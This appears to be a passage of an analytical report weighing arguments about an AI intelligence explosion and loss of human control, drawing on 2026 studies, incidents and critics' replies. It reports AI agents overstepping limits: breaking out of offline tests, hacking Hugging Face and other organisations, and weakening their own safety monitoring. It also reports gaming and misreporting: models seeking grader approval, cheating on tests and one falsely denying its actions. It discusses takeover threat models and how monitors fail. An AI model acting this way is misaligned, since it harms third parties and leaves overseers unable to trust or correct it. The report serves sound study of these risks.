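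Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for the first half of this argument. The research group found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling is a one-off gain and is little evidence about the feedback loop. METR's team had interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist did not, which is a good reason to give its judgement more weight. But METR itself thought causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the break appeared. It seems likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much less certain that it already does so by a factor of 1.7.

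### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a measure of progress that companies usually keep secret. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast amount of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models' losses and use them in shared safety standards.

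According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

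Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities once loss reached 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

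The old rate was unusually low, so the sevenfold change is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came nearly three years apart. A commenter on LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of human research at once and train larger models on computing power it had not been using. On this account, much of the sudden fall in loss is catching up. gw did not claim this was definitely true, only that METR should have considered it as the default explanation.

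The curve alone can't show who is right, because loss falls whether the cause is more chips, better text, human ideas or AI's ideas. Mowshowitz also warns that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

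Loss also misses progress made after pretraining. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general index of ability as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and made the same point about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models therefore still improved during the flat years in its loss record, and their overall ability did not start improving seven times as fast in February 2026. The record is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has started to improve quickly again, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

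### Open-ended research

All of these speed-ups come from people and AI working together. For the loop to run without people, AI must also choose promising questions, invent methods and recognise when a result is wrong. Two experiments from 2026 tested more directly whether AI can do this, and it did badly in both.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports, so a company that relied on them would still need people to check their work. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human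 method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. Those researchers rejected both of the agents' studies.

Neither experiment contradicts METR's finding, because an AI assistant that rarely has a good idea can still double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments for people who have good ideas. The two results are stronger evidence against the claim that companies can almost do without those people. But one invention task and two research questions are a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

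The mathematical results of late 2026 are the best reason to think AI's ideas are improving quickly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that in October an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for a central problem in computer science with no human input. These results refute the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know.

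But mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before any AI tried to prove it, and a computer could check every step of the proof. An AI researcher often has to decide which questions are worth asking and interpret noisy results that no program can certify. METR found a similar gap in programming. In a study listed among its *Notes* for March 2026, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

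Some AI research resembles a proof search, because researchers can measure which of two training methods gives the lower loss. But each comparison requires a training run, and a method that does better on a small model may do worse on a large one. Epoch AI's task also had a measurable goal, but the two models that had never seen the human method got only a small part of the way to it.

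## The second step: from misaligned systems to permanent loss of control

Faster AI research would not be a catastrophe in itself. If superintelligence reliably did what people wanted, an intelligence explosion might simply bring useful inventions sooner. The warnings speak of catastrophe because the people who give them think current training methods may produce systems that pursue something else, and that nobody could stop such a system once it far exceeded human abilities. Their argument has five links:

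1. Companies train AI systems by rewarding high scores.
2. A system trained this way may come to pursue the score itself, or power, instead of what people want.
3. A far more capable system could do this effectively.
4. People could not take back control.
5. Many people, or everyone, could die.

The first of these is ordinary practice, and researchers have observed early forms of the second. The other three concern systems that do not exist yet, so the case for them is based on inference and, for the later ones, conjecture.

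### Rewarding high scores

Reinforcement learning depends on a grader, usually another program, that scores the model's attempts at a task. The grader can only measure a stand-in for what the developers want. If it checks whether a program passes a set of tests, a model that tampers with the tests may score as well as one that writes good code. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from a decade ago, in which a game-playing agent kept collecting the same targets on a race course and never finished the race.

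A model can also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training scores could not have revealed the mistake, because going to that spot had always meant collecting the coin. Pachocki considers this the fundamental challenge of alignment. As AI systems become smarter, they work in situations less and less like those in their training, and developers find it hard to be sure how they will act.

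### Whether models pursue the score itself

A model that tries to please its grader behaves exactly like one that tries to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell the two apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse.

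Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
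|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, even though OpenAI's leaders were said to want the opposite. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. To check whether later versions simply absorb documents better and follow whatever is in them, the researchers used harmless questions of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and gave several authorities conflicting preferences. The late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, but its choices between users, company leaders and European law changed much less.

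They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style question, the first cheating model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the model it was built from. The second cheating model shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what its grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released had been through safety training, and it is now an old model. But newer models still show the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other public model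 it had tested with the same software.

The study does not show that o3 wanted power. The late version of o3 kept nearly all its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a model like this may behave well wherever a competent grader is watching. The danger arises when the grader is absent or easy to fool. The method also cannot distinguish a model that treats approval as its final goal from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The second kind would have no reason to keep behaving well once its graders lost their power over it.

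### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, they got onto the internet, communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public collection and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

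The agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed this against its goal of finding a solution.

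Other companies had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models hacked into three other organisations during testing, and in early August Meta reported that one of its models got around another company's security, according to Veiga. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

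In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on such behaviour, starting with six (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

These numbers are a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because they depend on what companies notice and choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This may be because Anthropic's models misbehave more or because Anthropic publishes more detail.

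### From cheating to seeking power

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk by Christiano (2023), tries to connect stealing the answers to a test with taking over the world. If people reward an AI system according to how much they like the results of its actions, it could raise its score a little by flattering them. It could do better by writing code that fools their tests, falsifying logs to hide its errors, or tampering with a server so that nobody could find out what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems that together disempowered humanity would ensure that nobody could ever go back and lower their scores.

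Christiano did not expect AI to move steadily along this scale. A half-successful deception is a mistake even for the system, because people notice it and give it a low score. A system corrected in this way might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave only when people would not find out. Both lessons earn the same scores in training, and he did not know which one a system would learn. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is over this question, because ordinary training will gradually fix the problem if systems learn the first lesson but hide it if they learn the second.

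A more general argument does not depend on reward. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system with nearly any goal would have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw something like it in July, when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. But the group was badly organised, and its members sometimes blocked one another's work. Agents have now been observed gathering power as a means to an assigned task, and it is reasonable to infer that more capable ones would do so on a larger scale. Nobody has observed an AI system trying to take control from humanity as a whole.

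There is also evidence that training instils some limits. According to Pachocki, the agents in the Hugging Face incident never tried to manipulate people into helping them, although they ignored other limits they had learned elsewhere. He also considers GPT-6 Astra, a later model, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he doubts that progress in alignment will stay ahead of progress in intelligence.

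### Whether an AI system could succeed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed to undermine human control, but not at levels that would allow loss of control. It set out three conditions for loss of control: the AI must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate where it has the opportunity to do so. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. But agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. To escape control, they would have to combine many such abilities over a long period in the real world.

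That judgement dates from February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident. The July agents sustained a joint effort for days and adapted to obstacles, which the report had described as a weak point of AI agents. They did not escape control in the report's sense, since OpenAI stopped them, but its assessment of agents' abilities now looks somewhat out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the judgement in August, but it cites the safety report as its source, so it adds little independent support.

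In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and reward hacking. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The evidence for deception was the broadest. Two studies of whether AI can copy itself and survive independently pointed in opposite directions, and the strongest study of whether models understand their own situation suggested that they did not. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

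Their main complaint was that experiments in artificial settings may not predict what AI does in real use. The July incident only partly answers this. Nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on Hugging Face, but it did ask agents to exploit software, and they chose the wrong target.

None of this settles whether a much more capable system could defeat human resistance. In his 2023 talk, Christiano imagined a world in which AI ran factories and data centres, wrote most code, would fight any war and did most of the monitoring of other AI. He thought that if all those systems turned on humans, they would probably win. He expected this to be true even in good futures, where the systems could take over but wouldn't. But he thought people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system of 2023 had turned on them. His argument therefore depended on how much people hand over to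 AI and how clever it is.

The faster scenario in the 2026 warnings does not fully fit this picture. If superintelligence emerged inside one company within months, it would not yet be running the world's factories or armies, so it would have to gain power by other means, such as hacking, persuasion or new weapons. Pachocki expects that agents will be able to get into all but the most secure computer systems, and so affect much of the world without a body. It is conjecture whether this would be enough to overcome governments that noticed and fought back.

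### What the incidents are evidence for

One objection to treating the incidents as signs of a coming takeover is that people had switched off some of the safeguards. OpenAI had reduced them in its cybersecurity tests to find out what its models could do. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies blamed much of what happened on minor operational mistakes that gave the agents online access, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often the products people use, with their safeguards on, would do such things, and better evidence of what the models do when little restrains them. That behavior matters for the warnings because the most capable system would first exist inside a company, which would have to test it before knowing what safeguards it needed.

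A second explanation is that the agents were merely too persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps long-running models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In October OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On this view, the agents resemble an employee who breaks a lock to finish a job on time but has no ambitions beyond the job. Companies might fix the problem by training models to give up sooner.

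Over-persistence fits much of the July incident, especially the agents' fixation on unsolved tasks. It doesn't explain why one of the agents in the October cases falsely denied what it had done, since lying afterwards doesn't help finish a task, though it might help get a good score. Harmless motives also wouldn't make a very capable system safe. If a superintelligence refused to stop working on an impossible problem, people could lose control of it even if it never wanted power for its own sake.

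Supporters of the warnings reply that their theory predicts minor incidents in weak systems. This is a fair reply, because Christiano said in 2023 that if the problems he described were real, there would probably be clear experimental evidence in advance. But the incidents support the theory only to the extent that they are more likely if it is true than if it is false. Suppose incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% chance if misalignment leads towards takeover, and a 60% chance if it is a passing engineering problem. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, enough to move someone from even odds to 60%. These figures are invented, but the second can't be very low, since persistent agents in leaky test environments would probably cause trouble either way.

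Future trends in incidents may not show which explanation is right either. If over-persistence is the cause, incidents should become rarer as companies improve their training. But visible incidents could also become rarer if systems learn to misbehave only when nobody will notice. A decline would be reassuring only if researchers could also check how models behave when they have no sign of being watched.

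### Whether people could take back control

The July episode shows that people could regain control of these systems, but also that they could take weeks to realise they needed to. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and by the next day it had connected their activity to Hugging Face. It stopped the tests and quarantined the main model. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, about seven weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Repairs after the outage wiped out the agents' message board, and the agents rebuilt it within days.

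A permanent loss of control would require AI that could survive a determined attempt to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own code and internal settings to new servers. Copying itself is one necessary step, but the system would also need to keep its copies running and out of reach while people searched for them.

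The argument that people could not recover from a superintelligence's escape is mostly an inference from how fast the system could act and how poorly people might understand it. To correct an AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act before the system can respond. Christiano expected people to rely on other AI systems for most of this work. Those monitors might fail at the same time as the systems they watch, particularly if companies had trained both in the same way.

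OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down before they act, and Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Other tools may catch some of what this method misses. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it had written nothing about one. Such tools can therefore detect some unwritten reasoning, but nobody knows how much they miss.

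### From lost control to mass death

The last link is the least argued. Christiano gave it only one clause in his September statement. Veiga lists ways experts have imagined an AI system might kill a great many people, including deploying weapons, identifying a lethal pathogen, manipulating governments into war, and disrupting food, energy and communications. The list doesn't explain why a system would do any of these things.

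AI systems might kill people in self-defence, because people who had lost control would try to regain it or might build a rival system. Many could also die in the struggle. Others could die from neglect. An audience member at Christiano's 2023 talk suggested that a failure of the power grid could already kill a large fraction of humanity, and Christiano found this plausible. If AI ran the grid, the farms and the supply chains, it could cause mass death by using them for something else, even if it didn't hate anyone.

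There are reasons to doubt that it would go this far. The more completely an AI system had taken control, the less of a threat people would pose to it, and the weaker its motive for killing them in self-defence. Keeping them alive might take few of its resources. Training might also have left it with some regard for human life, just as the July agents kept to one of their limits while breaking others. Permanent disempowerment without mass death is therefore a serious possibility. But a system determined to protect its goal permanently might never consider itself secure enough, or have enough resources, to leave people alone.

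Killing everyone is also harder than killing most people. A collapse of food and power supplies would probably leave survivors in remote places, so extinction would require AI to hunt them down or make the planet uninhabitable. No experiment or incident so far provides direct evidence about whether AI would do either. Anyone who estimates the probability of extinction, as Hubinger did, has to judge how likely that is.

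## What experts who disagree with the warnings argue

Experts who reject the insiders' warnings dispute different parts of the argument. Some doubt that an AI system could gain power that people had not given it. Others doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, or that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A smaller group thinks the insiders are far too optimistic.

### AI as a normal technology

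The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that ability alone gives AI power.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI system with a person using AI rather than a person working alone. They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI could greatly outperform a person using AI, as it does in chess. For a catastrophe to happen, a capable system would have to gain power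 and then use it against people. Alignment research mostly addresses the second step, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first.

They think slow adoption will help prevent a catastrophe. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Adoption is even slower where errors can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe. These experts argue that a system would therefore have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. For example,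 if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run a factory.

Their third claim is that people can control AI without solving alignment once and for all. Engineers already keep unreliable systems safe by limiting what they can access, monitoring them, and adding circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. Better defences against human hackers would also work against a misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

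They therefore accept that training can produce misaligned systems, but deny that a more capable system could seize power or that people would be unable to take it back, which are the third and fourth links of the insiders' argument. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero, and think nobody can give it a meaningful probability.

They also describe their forecast as the median outcome, which makes it easier to reconcile with some of the warnings. If Hubinger is right that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, there could still be up to a 90% chance that it doesn't, and the most likely future could be a normal one. Their forecast conflicts more directly with Christiano's "coin flip". A forecast of the median outcome is little evidence about the worst outcomes, so they need their argument about control to show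 that 10% is too high.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Their own scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

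The group also doubts that AI will stop near the human level. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the decades it took to develop self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently past AI learned, and that could change. In 1980, professional pundits seemed to be the best forecasters available. Superforecasters later beat them, and teams of superforecasters did better still, so the group sees no reason to assume that the current record is the limit.

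The two sides partly agree about controlling AI through monitoring and restrictions. The AI Futures Project thinks these measures will work while AI is close to human ability, and will give people time to find something better. But ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that some software can be fully trusted. A spy agency can't assume that its staff can be trusted, so it also has to worry about their loyalty. The group thinks people would have a similar problem with superintelligence, and that alignment would then matter more than security.

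The forecasters call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the "key point of disagreement". They expected it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems capable enough to overturn today's assumptions about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually. They say their argument for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because people would still take time to put the results to use.

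Their argument about control is less secure. They write that control is much more tractable if AI will not be "meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance", a premise the two sides dispute. An AI system that could far outperform a person with AI assistance at hacking, persuasion or strategy might take power that nobody gave it, and slow adoption would offer little protection. Without such an advantage, people could still check what their systems were doing, even after an intelligence explosion.

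### How the essay's expectations fared in 2026

The incidents of 2026 contradicted several expectations that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in their essay. They had expected risks to arise mainly from the use of AI, not its development, but the Hugging Face agents were still being tested. They had also expected agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations. The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company and gained nothing on their test by doing so. They also took access that nobody had offered them, without first earning trust in minor jobs.

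In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted underestimating how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity.

They still think the incidents are mainly about security. In their view, known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and extra investment is likely to achieve more in control than in alignment. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, but they now call control an unsolved problem and say people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can work, and want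 companies to be liable for what their agents do. Someone who expects companies to invest too little in control could accept most of their analysis and still fear a catastrophe.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because rogue agents became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This describes the summer reasonably well, but the insiders' theory also predicts minor early incidents. Any agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the record.

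The essay made two testable predictions. The first, still unresolved, is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Earlier in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated that language models would match superforecasters by mid-2027, but matching individuals would be a weaker result than outperforming teams.

The second prediction is that AI will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. People often make small gifts to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such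 gifts were a poor test.

Mathematics is harder to reconcile with the premise about people assisted by AI. Claude outpaced Alpöge near the end of the Riemann proof, even though he was working with AI. But that is one field, and a computer could check the answer. If the same thing happened in running a company or planning a military campaign, where nobody can check each step, it would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. It would also be strong evidence if an AI system gained money or computing power without permission and kept it after people tried to take it back. The July agents gained such resources without permission but did not keep them.

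### Whether language models can become superintelligent

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He objects to an earlier part of the argument because he thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next, at his own company, AMI Labs.

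LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, according to Park Ji-eun's (2026) report for the South Korean news site iNews24. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduced knowledge people had already accumulated, and that it did not understand the physical world well enough. He also expected AI to advance gradually in many fields, so he thought no system could suddenly appear with the power to dominate everyone.

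LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is important because AI research consists largely of those two things. A language model that could not load a dishwasher might still help to build its successor. His own project also limits his objection. If world models work, they will be able to predict the results of their actions, which would be useful to a system trying to gain power. His case against language models is therefore a reason to expect superintelligence later or by another route, and does not rule it out. The rest of his argument against the warnings depends on his claim that progress will be gradual.

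LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the rogue agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them). His criticism of the sandboxes is well supported, and Kapoor and Narayanan broadly agree with it. His claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to accept, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and one of them had reasoned that they arguably had no permission.

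The large gains of 2026 in mathematics, programming and hacking fit fairly well with LeCun's view that AI progress is uneven. A language model that handled unfamiliar physical situations without special training would be evidence against his view that such models are a dead end. His claim that progress must be gradual would be weaker if a single system improved abruptly across many unrelated fields.

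Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, shares LeCun's doubt about language models but takes the incidents more seriously. He replied to Coxon and Hubinger the day after Coxon resigned, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, does it, reports the result to the model and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents without serious trouble. Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow kind that combines four features:

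- It has powerful hacking tools.
- Its language model will answer dangerous or illegal requests.
- The program has few or no checks on which actions it will carry out.
- It runs for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision.

His solution is to stop making this kind of agent more powerful, which he thinks would cost the companies almost no revenue. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. So he rejects the argument's first step, from today's systems to superintelligence, but agrees that companies are taking unacceptable risks.

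Newport's list describes the July agents well. But Hubinger was writing about superintelligence, and Newport is guessing when he suggests that Hubinger meant agents like those of July. The fourth feature is also more central to the companies' plans than Newport acknowledges. OpenAI wants an automated researcher, which would have to work for long stretches with little supervision. If companies gave up agents that work this way, they would also give up much of the feedback loop that the insiders fear.

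A serious incident involving an agent with ordinary safeguards and no hacking tools would count against Newport's diagnosis. The two OpenAI agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring may be an early, mild example. Agents that could do open-ended AI research without human help would challenge his deeper claim. The two experiments described earlier suggest that the models tested in 2026 could not yet do this.

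### Whether superintelligence would kill everyone

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks superintelligence will presumably exist one day, but he objects to the step from there to human extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but sees less reason to trust their expertise about the wider world. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and thinks the people giving the warnings know little about how wars work.

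This is a good objection to estimates of extinction risk, but it hardly affects Christiano's estimate, which is for loss of control. Marcus would have reason to reconsider if experts in biology, infrastructure and war examined a detailed plan for killing everyone and could not find a way to stop it. The lack of a public plan like this is only modest evidence for his side, since anyone who had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

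Marcus considers Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the best attempt at an explanation so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They accept every step of the insiders' argument and reject the hope that any step will fail.

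Experts who warn of catastrophe start from the fact that developers do not write an AI system's goals into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody knows what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence would probably end up with strange goals that did not include people, and it might then kill people in self-defence or through neglect. They add that engineers usually learn from failures, but could not learn from the first failure with a superintelligence because everyone would be dead.

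One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that AI developers can, to some extent, inspect their systems and correct them when they go wrong, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not be enough, because a system can learn to look good to the people correcting it, and because corrections that work on a weak system may fail on a much stronger one. By 2025 Soares was saying that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards, according to *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025).

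When asked how a superintelligence would kill people, Yudkowsky usually answers that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas humans would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. A superintelligence would first need a way to overcome that advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also hard to compare with Hubinger's because it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Suppose "almost certainly" means 95%. If there is a 60% chance that a company builds superintelligence by 2036, the chance that it kills everyone is 0.6 × 95%, or 57%, and Hubinger's 10% minimum looks very low. If the chance of building it by then is only 10%, the chance that it kills everyone falls to 9.5%. A reader could therefore accept their claim and still think that 10% within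 a decade is about right.

Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict how it will act in situations unlike its training. They should also become less confident if highly capable systems repeatedly have a real chance to escape, with no sign that anyone is watching, and don't take it. They could reply that good behaviour in weaker systems reveals little about a superintelligence, but then bad behaviour would reveal little either, and they could not use the incidents of 2026 as evidence for their view.

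## How a judgement becomes a percentage

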